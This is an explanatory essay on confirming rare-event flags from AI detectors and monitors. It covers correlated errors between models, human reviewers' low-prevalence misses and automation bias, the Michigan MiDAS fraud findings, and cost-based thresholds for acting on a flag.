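Here $n$ is the number of models and $\bar{\rho}$ is their average correlation. Nine models with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and adding more equally correlated models could never raise this above 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% that independence would imply. Kohli included many sentences on which humans disagree, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings, which models would also tend to share.

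The models tested in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three competing companies. Each of the three correctly picked the better of two AI responses 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. For two judges with the same error rate $e$ and correlation $\rho$, the chance that one repeats the other's error is $e + \rho(1-e)$. With an error rate of 8% and a correlation of 0.56, that is about 60%.

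If a second monitor in the running example repeated 60% of the detector's false flags, about 6,000 innocent cases would still be flagged and the PPV would be 1.3%, barely above the detector's own. This is only an illustration, because none of these studies measured the errors of monitors that look for rare abuse.

*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) provides some contrary evidence. Five models searched computer logs for traces of a break-in, a task much closer to monitoring than quiz questions are, and few of their false alarms coincided. Across the tasks, 350 distinct false alarms came from only one or two of the models, and with one way of presenting the logs, just 19 came from four or more. The paper suggests that combining different models might therefore reduce false positives. Even 19 may be far more than independent errors would produce,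 because a log contains so many innocent entries. Still, requiring four models to agree would have removed nearly all the false alarms, along with some true ones. How much a second model helps evidently depends on the task, and results on quiz questions are a poor guide to it.

### Making the second test more independent

The most reliable remedy is to use a different kind of evidence. After a face match, that means checking where the suspect was, what he bought or whose phone was near the scene, rather than comparing the faces again. After a monitor has flagged the text of a conversation, it could mean examining the account's payment details or earlier behaviour. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion piece, suggests removing the algorithm's suggestion and asking what reliable, independently obtained evidence still connects the person with the offence. The evidence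 must be independently obtained because removing the search result from Robert Williams's file would still have left an identification of him, even though he was in the line-up only because of the search.

Just using a different product is a weaker form of this remedy. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as three models from Google did. Pairing a leading model with a small, openly available one reduced the correlation between their errors to 0.07. The small models were much less accurate, answering about 66% of questions correctly, but a weaker test can still be the better second test. A monitor that confirms 90% of real cases and 60% of the first monitor's false flags has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. One that confirms 70% of real cases and 20% of the false flags has a ratio of 3.5. This second monitor also misses more real cases,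 which may rule it out where a missed case would do serious harm.

Another remedy is to hide the first result from the reviewer. This prevents the reviewer from following the detector, but it doesn't make hard cases easier. The volunteers in the face recognition study never saw the algorithms' results and still accepted a fifth of the most convincing false matches. Similarly, an officer who runs a line-up without knowing which man is the suspect cannot steer the witness, but the witness may still mistake a look-alike for the culprit. Removing the score from the screen is not enough if reviewers receive only flagged cases, because they then know the detector's result for every case. The organisation also has to mix in cases that the detector did not flag.

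Whatever the organisation chooses, it should measure the second test on the first test's errors. To do this, it draws a random sample of flagged cases, investigates each one thoroughly without relying on either test, and counts how many of the innocent ones the second test confirms. This takes much less work than measuring the detector's own false positive rate, because in the running example a sample of 200 flags contains about 198 innocent cases. If the reviewer confirms 40 of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 26%, which rules out the 5% from the trial on random cases. The sample would contain only about two real cases, so the organisation needs a separate set of known real cases to measure how many the second test wrongly clears.

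An average correlation is not an adequate substitute for this count. In one experiment, Hossain and colleagues altered the reference answers so that a subgroup of the models failed together. The average correlation between the models' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the panel looked more independent even though its majority decisions had become less reliable. If an organisation has no data on shared errors, Fanshawe and colleagues advise trying a range of plausible correlations. In the running example, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.25 lowers the PPV after review from 14% to 1.3%.

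## How well human reviewers judge flagged cases

A human reviewer is another test in the sequence, with a sensitivity and a specificity. A classifier's error rates change only when the model or the cases change, but a reviewer's also depend on how many real cases they have seen lately, how long they have been on shift and what the screen displayed before they decided. An organisation can therefore make the same staff much better or worse at reviewing, often unintentionally.

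Signal detection theory, which psychologists borrowed from radar engineering, separates two ways in which a reviewer can change. Suppose every case leaves the reviewer with an impression of how suspicious it is. These impressions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for innocent cases and on $d'$ for real ones. The reviewer confirms a case if the impression exceeds a threshold $t$. Then

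$$\text{sensitivity} = \Phi(d' - t), \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \Phi(-t)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. The distance $d'$ measures how well the reviewer can tell real cases from innocent ones, and $t$ measures caution.

In the running example, a reviewer confirmed 90% of the flagged cases that were real and 20% of those that were innocent. These rates correspond to a $d'$ of 2.12 and a threshold of 0.84. The table shows the effect of raising or lowering the threshold by 0.5 while $d'$ stays at 2.12.

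| Threshold | Real cases confirmed (of 90) | Innocent cases confirmed (of 9,999) | PPV after review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.34 | 87 | about 3,660 | 2.3% |
| 0.84 | 81 | about 2,000 | 3.9% |
| 1.34 | 70 | about 900 | 7% |

All three reviewers are equally good at telling the cases apart, but a manager who tracks only the PPV would think the reviewer in the last row is the most skilled.

### Rare targets

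People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had 12 observers look for tools in cluttered displays of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. The observers missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, 16% when one display in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The false alarm rate was 0.03%. Observers also decided much sooner that a display contained no tool when tools were rare. In a 2007 experiment with X-ray images of luggage, the miss rate for rare targets reached 46%. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found the effect in professionals as well, in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*.

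A hospital experiment came closer to real working conditions. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing an added case. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in one laboratory session, where half of the mammograms showed cancer.

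| Setting | Cancers missed | Healthy women recalled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinic, about 1% with cancer | 30% | 20% |
| Laboratory, 50% with cancer | 12% | 27% |

The clinic missed 15 cancers, seven of which all six laboratory readers found. A recall raised the odds of cancer about as much in the clinic (0.70 / 0.20 = 3.5) as in the laboratory (0.88 / 0.27 = 3.3). An all-clear was much weaker evidence in the clinic, where it cut the odds of cancer to 38% of their earlier value, compared with 16% in the laboratory. The two settings differed in more than prevalence, since everyone in the laboratory knew it was a study. The difference in recalls was also not statistically significant. Still, radiologists would probably try harder for patients who seemed real, which would have led them to miss fewer cancers in the clinic.

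*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), the newest meta-analysis, combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, observers were far more cautious about reporting them, by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, but rarity had no reliable effect on $d'$, their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets. The true shift in caution is probably smaller, because small studies reported the largest effects and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data. Professional searchers were not reliably less susceptible than novices.

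Psychologists disagree about why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff argued in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) that many misses are hasty key presses, which observers will correct if they have the chance. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 that people still miss some kinds of rare target even when they can correct themselves. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention. An undo button is easy enough to add that it is worth having under either account, but it won't help a reviewer whose attention was elsewhere.

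### What the detector does to the queue

Real cases are more common among the flagged cases a reviewer sees than among all monitored cases. In the running example, one monitored case in 10,000 is real, compared with one flagged case in 112. That is about 90 times as common, but the prevalence among flagged cases is still only 0.9%, close to the prevalence at which Wolfe's observers missed 30% of targets.

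Adding another automated test before human review can therefore increase the number of real cases found, even though the test wrongly clears some. As an illustration, if reviewers miss real cases at the rates Wolfe found, they find 63 of the 90 real cases (70%) when they review the detector's flags directly. If the second test of the running example screens the flags first, it wrongly clears nine real cases but raises the prevalence in the queue to 14%. At the miss rate for a prevalence of 10%, reviewers then find 68 of the remaining 81 (84%). They also review about 580 cases instead of 10,089.

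Enrichment helps less with rare kinds of case. Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs analysed a smartphone game in which players search luggage for 78 illegal items that appear at different rates. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Reviewers could likewise miss credible threats in a moderation queue where one flag in five is real, if nearly all of the real cases are spam and only one in a thousand is a threat.

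However, most reviewers of flagged cases do less searching than Wolfe's observers. The detector has already picked out a passage or a face, and the reviewer decides whether it belongs in a category. Rarity can have the opposite effect in such tasks. Levari and colleagues showed in 2018 that people who classify items one at a time, without learning whether they are right, widen a category as its members become rarer. Caruso and colleagues describe this as *prevalence-induced concept change*. It would move a reviewer towards the first row of the threshold table, where the real cases stay flagged but so do more than a third of the innocent ones.

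Whether people become more or less willing to say "yes" seems to depend on feedback. When targets are rare and observers learn after every case whether they were right, they mostly hear that they were right to say "no", and become more reluctant to say "yes". In one face-matching task, this low-prevalence effect appeared only with such feedback. In several realistic search tasks without feedback, the effect disappeared, but people did not reliably become too ready to say "yes" either. Content moderators seldom learn the truth about a case, so their judgements could shift in either direction or not at all, and an organisation can't simply apply a correction taken from laboratory studies.

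### Following wrong advice

Reviewers usually know the detector's result, so they may be subject to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion, or its failure to flag a problem, despite contrary evidence. In a 2023 experiment on this bias by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers chose a grade to show with each image and presented it as the output of a new AI system. The first ten grades were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives the results.

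| Radiologists | Graded correctly, suggestion correct | Graded correctly, suggestion wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. Some of the drop may have occurred because the cases with wrong suggestions were harder. A wrong grade is not the same as a missed cancer, and nobody's treatment depended on the answers. The 30% error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use. Frequent errors give people more reason to be suspicious, but it is not obvious which way the higher rate biases the result.

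In an eye-tracking study, ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI had failed to mark, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. Any review interface that highlights part of a case could create a similar risk, because a reviewer who looks only at the highlighted message in a conversation may miss a worse one further down.

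Newer trials study written advice from language models rather than images. In one that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six written cases. Half of them received unmodified suggestions from a language model, and the other half received suggestions with serious deliberate errors in three of the cases. Despite this training, the physicians with the faulty suggestions reasoned less accurately. Because all the participants had taken the course, the trial couldn't show whether it helped. In a small pilot from October 2026, *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants, mostly from nursing, reported less trust in incorrect recommendations than in correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. Asking reviewers how much they trust a detector is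 therefore a poor way to find out how they handle its mistakes.

The problem may come from advice in general more than from machines. In another experiment Sánchez cites, physicians received the same wrong advice labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell about equally in both cases. Replacing the detector's score with a note from a senior colleague might therefore not remove the problem.

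In all of these experiments, the advice was right at least half the time. In the running example, each flag implies that the case is real, and 99 in 100 flags are wrong. A reviewer will soon stop believing them, as Axelsson feared his security officer would. Automation bias is more dangerous with a good detector, because a reviewer who has confirmed 200 correct flags in a row has little reason to look closely at the next one.

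### Rejecting correct advice

People also reject correct machine advice. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasting errors became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a human. In the 2025 Küper study, 223 dermatologists relied more on correct AI advice than on incorrect advice, but mostly relied on their own judgement.

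Human review can lose most of a good system's advantage in accuracy. In a trial Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians diagnosed difficult written cases using either conventional resources alone or those resources and GPT-4. The median scores were 74% without the model and 76% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why the physicians gained so little from the model. They may have dismissed correct suggestions or asked it poor questions.

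Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, measured the reasons more directly with 180 radiologists and an AI system that was more accurate than most of them. Access to the AI's predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own reading, and they treated the two as independent evidence although both came from the same X-ray. The previous section described the same mistake in organisations that multiply likelihood ratios.

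The broadest evidence is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. Humans with AI did better than humans alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, such as classifying images or spotting fake reviews, which are the tasks most like reviewing flags. Combining the two tended to help when humans were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. A plausible reason is that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing the AI's mistakes.

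Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) replied in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy* that most of those experiments never gave participants a chance to learn when to trust the AI. They reanalysed the same studies and found better combined human-AI results where participants learned the outcome after each decision. Explanations from the AI tended to help with this feedback and hurt without it. The studies being compared also differ in other ways, so this evidence is suggestive at best. It also seems to conflict with the research on rare targets, in which feedback after every case made people miss more. An organisation could perhaps help reviewers learn when to trust the AI, while avoiding those extra misses, by giving feedback on a training set with plenty of real cases.

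The meta-analysis is also hard to apply to rare events, because its benchmark is the better of the human and the AI, each doing the whole task. No human can read the running example's million cases, so the realistic alternative to a detector plus a reviewer is the detector alone with a stricter threshold. The reviewer is worth adding if the combination outperforms that alternative, even if a human who could read every case would do better than both.

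### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, a system for detecting fraud in benefit claims. When a claimant's report did not match the employer's, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. If no satisfactory answer arrived within ten days, MiDAS could issue a finding of fraud without any employee looking at the file. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended.

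The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 and published the results in 2017.

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share wrong | PPV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 15% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 56% |

(The often quoted figure of 93% comes from an earlier batch of 22,427 automated findings.)

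The odds that a finding was right were about seven times as high when an employee was involved. If the two groups of cases had been alike, the employees would have added evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 7, but the groups probably differed. Claimants who answered the questionnaire may have been more likely both to reach an employee and to be obviously innocent or guilty. "Some human involvement" could also mean anything from a proper investigation to a few clicks. The figures leave out claims that employees cleared, so they can't be used to estimate how much fraud the employees missed.

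Even if the figures are taken at face value, nearly 10,000 people were wrongly found to have committed fraud after a human had taken part. Requiring a human somewhere in the process would have prevented the worst results, but the system would still have been wrong almost as often as it was right.

### When to show the detector's score

The simplest protection against automation bias is to let reviewers decide before they see the detector's output. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, compared this with showing the computer's marks on a mammogram from the start. Participants who searched first and saw the marks afterwards missed fewer cancers overall, with no increase in false alarms. In a version where participants could choose whether to see the marks, few did, which is another example of under-reliance.

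Recording an initial judgement also lets the organisation see how a reviewer's judgement changed after seeing the score. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, from June 2026, reports the reasons trainee radiologists gave for revising a first reading. When they changed the grade, they were about as likely to say that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked as to say that they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. If a reviewer goes from "probably" to "certainly" because the machine agrees, the file looks stronger even though the reviewer has added no evidence to it.

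If scores vary a lot, hiding them from reviewers is worthwhile even when the queue contains only flagged cases. The organisation can combine the reviewer's blind verdict with the score afterwards, using likelihood ratios measured on its own cases. The reviewer then doesn't have to do this calculation, which the radiologists in Agarwal's study got wrong.

Explanations are a less reliable safeguard. Sánchez points out that explanations computed after a prediction may not reflect how the model reached it, and that a persuasive one can raise trust in wrong answers as well as right ones. *The message matters* reports that changes to the wording of a computer's yes-or-no recommendation affected how well people detected rare cancers. A label such as "possible match, unverified" may well lead to different decisions from "match found", and an organisation could test both labels on past cases in a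 few days.

### Two readers and an arbitrator

A second reviewer can catch the first one's mistakes, as long as neither sees the other's verdict. The rule for settling disagreements matters a great deal. Suppose two reviewers each confirm 90% of the flagged cases that are real and 20% of those that are innocent, their errors are independent, and a third reviewer with the same error rates settles disagreements.

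| Rule | Real cases confirmed (of 90) | Innocent cases confirmed (of 9,999) | PPV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One reviewer | 81 | 2,000 | 3.9% |
| Either of two confirms | 89 | 3,600 | 2.4% |
| Both confirm | 73 | 400 | 15% |
| Arbitrator settles disagreements | 87 | 1,040 | 8% |

Arbitration is the only rule here that reduces both kinds of error compared with a single reviewer. It requires about 23,400 readings instead of 10,089, because the two reviewers disagree on nearly a third of the innocent cases. The gain is an upper limit, since reviewers with the same training tend to make mistakes on the same cases.

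Some experiments found that working with a partner reduced the misses caused by low prevalence, but others, including one by Wolfe's group, did not. When one of the readers is an AI, the results again depend mostly on the rule for resolving disagreements. In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis from January 2026, replacing one human reader with an AI left cancer detection about the same, while the change in recalls ranged from a slight decrease to a 90% increase. The large increases came from studies that recalled a woman if either reader gave a positive result.

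### Seeding the queue with known cases

If people miss rare targets because they expect none, an organisation can add artificial ones. Airports do this through *threat image projection*, inserting a fictitious gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag and telling the screener immediately afterwards that it was a test. They have used it mainly to train and monitor screeners, but it may also improve detection directly.

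In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a letter T among Ls. One display in ten contained a T. When the researchers scattered 50 extra displays, each containing a T and followed by feedback, among the 250 ordinary ones, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays with hardly any more false alarms. The benefit was mostly limited to targets that resembled the added ones. Further experiments suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common and that feedback alone did not explain it.

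The seeded cases have to look like the cases the organisation fears missing, including the very rare types. In the running example, raising the prevalence in the review queue from 0.9% to 10% would take about 1,020 known real cases and add a tenth to the workload. Reaching 50% would take about 9,900 and nearly double it. Few organisations have a thousand real cases that reviewers won't recognise, and for material such as child abuse images, showing reviewers more than necessary is itself harmful.

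The evidence is also more mixed than Becker's result suggests. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms. The 2016 study *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting cases did not improve sensitivity over double reading. Seeding is easier to justify as a way to measure reviewers, because it does that whether or not it makes them more alert.

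### Workload and practice

The running example's 10,089 flags would take 336 hours to review at two minutes each. If that many flags arrived every day, ten reviewers working six hours each would have 21 seconds per case. At that speed, a reviewer can't read a long conversation, let alone look for evidence outside it. The organisation then has to raise the detector's threshold, add an automated test or review only a sample, and it should make that choice openly instead of leaving it to hurried reviewers.

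How long people can review without a break is less clear. In 1948 Norman Mackworth found that people watching a clock-like dial for rare jumps of the pointer detected noticeably fewer after half an hour. European aviation rules normally limit screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray viewing, followed by at least ten minutes of other work. In a trial of nearly 1.2 million women in English breast screening, Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues tried to counter fatigue by having the second reader go through each batch in reverse order, so that the two readers would not be tired on the same cases. However, cancer detection was the same as with the usual order. In the laboratory, forcing people to slow down has not removed the low-prevalence effect either. Limits on workload are probably most useful for ensuring enough time per case, since more cases in the same hours leave less time for each.

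Automation can also weaken reviewers' skill. Sánchez reports that 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres found precancerous growths (adenomas) in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without AI in the three months before AI assistance became routine, and in 22.4% of those they performed without it in the three months after. The study compared two periods without random assignment, so a change in patients or effort could explain some or all of the fall.

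Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, explain why an organisation might deliberately let its reviewers' skills decline. The better an automated checker works, the less extra human skill adds while the checker is running, so spending on practice looks less worthwhile. In their numerical illustration, which uses assumed parameters rather than observed data, an organisation with a very good checker keeps no routine practice. It detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works and 21.5% when the checker first fails. An organisation with a less informative checker detects 86.8% while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails.

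Retraining reviewers after a failure does not help with the cases they judge before the training takes effect. Gan and Gan calculate that if a team loses 10% of its skill each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect, the team must start with 37% more skill than the job requires. Some regulators already require a minimum amount of practice. An American reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter to keep an active licence, and an airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. A comparable rule for reviewers would require them to regularly judge a batch of real and innocent cases without the detector. Their results would also show their unaided sensitivity and specificity.

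### Nominal and effective oversight

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, for reasons that include automation bias and poor judgement about when to override. He also argues that requiring human oversight can make a flawed system look acceptable, and that it shifts blame for errors from the officials who bought the system to the employee who approved its output. Green proposes that agencies be required to show, before using an algorithm, that it is appropriate and that their proposed form of oversight works, and to submit both claims to public scrutiny.

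The MiDAS figures support his point that "some human involvement" guarantees little. The law's vagueness about competence also supports it. Gan and Gan note that the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively and that overseers have the necessary training, but does not specify how overseers are to keep their skill once AI does the routine work.

In some studies, human review has been much more than a formality. Untrained volunteers in the 2026 face recognition study rejected about four-fifths of the most convincing false matches. AI-supported breast screening found more cancers while keeping radiologists in the decision. Kunar's participants made fewer misses when two screens were shown in a different order. These results are consistent with Green's complaint that policies assume such performance without testing for it, but they count against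 the stronger view that people cannot do the task well under any conditions.

Review is purely nominal if reviewers confirm the same share of false flags as of correct ones, because the likelihood ratio is then 1 and the PPV is the same as for the detector alone. A high rate of agreement with the detector does not prove that review is nominal. If 98% of flags are correct, a careful reviewer and one who approves everything will both agree with the detector nearly all the time. The organisation can tell them apart by adding known innocent cases to the queue as flags and counting how many each reviewer rejects.

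## Deciding what a flag may trigger

After review, an organisation still has to decide what to do about each remaining case. It might ban an account, stop a payment, call the police or do nothing. In the running example, a detector followed by one reviewer whose errors are independent of the detector's leaves 81 real cases and 500 innocent ones, a PPV of 14%. Whether 14% is enough depends on how much harm a wrongful action does compared with leaving a real case alone.

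### The odds at which acting is worthwhile

Let $p$ be the probability that a case is real, $C_w$ the cost of acting against an innocent person and $C_m$ the cost of failing to act on a real case. Acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_w$, and doing nothing has an expected cost of $p\,C_m$. Acting is therefore the better choice if

$$p\,C_m > (1-p)\,C_w, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{C_w}{C_m}$$

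The left side is the posterior odds from Bayes' theorem. After one review the odds are 81 to 500, so acting makes sense only if a missed case is more than about six times as harmful as a wrongful action. The table gives this threshold for each stage of the running example.

| Stage | Real cases | Innocent cases | A missed case must cost more than |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detector alone | 90 | 9,999 | 111 wrongful actions |
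| One review, independent errors | 81 | 500 | 6 wrongful actions |
| One review, shared errors | 81 | 2,000 | 25 wrongful actions |
| Third test, independent errors | 73 | 5 | 0.07 wrongful actions |

An organisation that wrongly assumes independent errors will think it needs a ratio of 6 when it needs one of 25.

How much weight to give each kind of error is a value judgement, and people disagree about it. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that punishing an innocent person is ten times as bad as letting a guilty one escape, then punishment requires odds of guilt of at least 10 to 1, or a probability of about 91%.

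$C_m$ should include only the harm that the action would prevent. If a banned user can open another account the same afternoon, the ban prevents little, and the odds needed to justify it are higher. When a benefits office wrongly stops a payment, the claimant loses the money, so an office that counts only its own costs will stop payments too readily.

### When another test is better than acting

In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (1980), Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer added testing to a doctor's choice between treating a suspected disease and leaving it alone. A doctor who tests then treats only if the result is positive. Testing is the best option when the probability of disease lies between two thresholds. Below the lower threshold, the disease is too unlikely for a test to be worthwhile. Above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing, because a negative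 result would too often be wrong.

The same reasoning applies to flags. Suppose a test costs $T$ and has sensitivity $s$ and false positive rate $f$. Compared with doing nothing, acting at once saves $p\,C_m - (1-p)\,C_w$ on average, and testing first saves $p\,s\,C_m - (1-p)\,f\,C_w - T$. Setting the saving from testing equal to zero gives the lower threshold, and setting it equal to the saving from acting gives the upper one:

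$$p_{\text{lower}} = \frac{f\,C_w + T}{f\,C_w + s\,C_m} \qquad\qquad p_{\text{upper}} = \frac{(1-f)\,C_w - T}{(1-f)\,C_w + (1-s)\,C_m}$$

Suppose a wrongful action costs $1,000 and a missed case $3,000. Without a further test, the organisation should act only on cases with more than a 25% chance of being real. The 581 reviewed cases each have a 14% chance, so it would leave them all alone. But the third test of the running example costs $10, catches 90% of real cases and wrongly confirms 1% of innocent ones. With that test available, testing is the best choice for any case whose chance of being real is between 0.7% and 76%. The organisation should therefore test all 581 cases and act on the ones that test positive, which have a 94% chance of being real.

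A more expensive test narrows the range, and in this example no case is worth testing once the test costs more than about $670, including any harm that may occur while the organisation waits for the result. A nearly free test that hardly ever clears a real case widens the range by pushing the upper threshold towards 100%. Such a test is worth running before a severe action even if the organisation is already fairly sure the case is real.

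### Matching the action to the probability

Most organisations have several actions to choose from, with different drawbacks and benefits. The next table uses invented figures, on a scale where a real case that nobody acts on does 100 units of harm.

| Action | Harm if the person is innocent | Harm prevented if the case is real | Best choice above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning | 1 | 20 | 5% |
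| 24-hour suspension | 5 | 40 | 17% |
| Permanent ban | 45 | 80 | 50% |
| Report to the police | 245 | 100 | 91% |

Each threshold in the last column comes from comparing an action with the next milder one. A ban does 40 more units of harm than a suspension if the person is innocent and prevents 40 more units if the case is real, so it is the better choice only when the probability of a real case is above 50%. If a ban were the only action available, it would be justified above 36%. Having a milder alternative therefore raises the probability needed for a severe action. With these values, a flag from the detector alone would trigger only further review, a case that passed one review would lead to a warning, and one that passed the third test would go to the police.

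OpenAI escalates its responses in this way for requests that sexualise children. Business Standard reports that ChatGPT removes the flagged conversation, shows a warning and pauses the user's access for 24 hours, and that repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure and a police report. However, repeated flags can result from the same mistake, for instance if a child-protection worker keeps asking ordinary questions about the subject.

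### Review capacity

Ten minutes per flag is enough for a reviewer to read the conversation and some of the account's history. At that rate, the running example's 10,089 flags take about 1,680 hours to review, roughly a working year for one person. If the million cases are a week's traffic, the organisation needs about 48 full-time reviewers.

Suppose the organisation has only 24 hours of reviewer time, enough for about 145 flags. A random selection of that size would include one or two real cases. The organisation could instead use the stricter detector threshold described earlier, which halves the sensitivity and cuts the false positive rate to 0.01%. It would then get 145 flags, 45 of them real. Reviewers should therefore start with the highest scores, adjusted for how serious each case would be, because a flag with a 2% chance of being planned violence may deserve a ten-minute review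 more than one with a 30% chance of being spam.

The organisation also has to decide what happens while flags await review. A backlog harms innocent people if they are suspended until someone reviews their case, and it harms the victims of real cases if nothing is done before review. Backlogs grow quickly. A team that receives 10,089 flags a week and clears 8,000 will have more than 20,000 waiting after ten weeks.

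### Whether one result should settle a case

A common rule is that a single result should inform a decision but not settle it. For rare properties, probability mostly supports this rule. In the running example, a positive result from a single test would need a likelihood ratio above 9,999 to make a randomly chosen case more likely real than not, and few tests come near that.

A high PPV may be wrong. If an organisation calculates a PPV of 90% from a base rate that is ten times too high, the true figure is 47%. A second, independent result with a likelihood ratio of 18 would raise it to 94%. The PPV is also an average over everyone flagged, and a quick look at a case may show that the case belongs to a group in which nearly all flags are false. When many decisions rest on one data source, a fault in that source harms many people at once.

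Detaining a defendant before trial is a particularly severe action, and American courts base the decision partly on one score. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, examined tools that label some defendants as high risk for violence. In most places, police arrest only 2% to 5% of released defendants for a violent felony before trial. Pollanen estimates that current tools have likelihood ratios of about 2 to 6. The table uses a ratio of 4.

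| Base rate | PPV of a "high risk" label | Detentions per violent offence prevented |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 17% | 6 |
| 3% | 11% | 9 |
| 2% | 8% | 13 |

The last column is one divided by the PPV, which Pollanen calls the *number needed to detain*. (He gives it as 6 to 9 in one passage and 7 to 10 in another, but by his own figures it is 13 at a base rate of 2%.) At a base rate of 3%, the courts would detain about eight people who would not have been arrested for violence for every one who would. Reaching a PPV of 50% at that base rate would take a likelihood ratio of 32. Recalibration adjusts the scores so that the stated probabilities match the observed rates. It cannot help here because it leaves the defendants in the same order, so the scores are no better at distinguishing those who would be arrested for violence from those who would not.

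In federal cases, the government must prove dangerousness by "clear and convincing evidence", which judges in one survey equated with a probability of about 75%. Pollanen uses the 75% figure only as a comparison, because the law does not express the standard as a number.

The base rates may be too low, because they come from defendants whom judges chose to release, who are probably less dangerous than those detained, and because some violence never leads to an arrest. Doubling the base rate from 3% to 6% would raise the PPV to 20%. However, Pollanen also assumes that detention prevents every offence that a correctly labelled person would have committed. He cites a study by Dobbie, Goldin and Yang in which releasing borderline defendants led to roughly one extra violent crime per 200 releases. Those defendants did not all have a high-risk label, so the figures are not directly comparable,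 but the study gives some reason to think that nine detentions per prevented offence is optimistic.

### The dispute over statistical evidence

Some philosophers think statistical evidence alone is not enough to punish someone or hold them liable, even if it makes the claim against them highly probable. In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom paid. The organiser issued no tickets, and sues one spectator at random for the price of admission. The probability that this spectator didn't pay is 50.1%, and civil courts require only that a claim be more likely true than false. Yet it seems wrong to make him pay, since by the same argument the organiser could win against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid.

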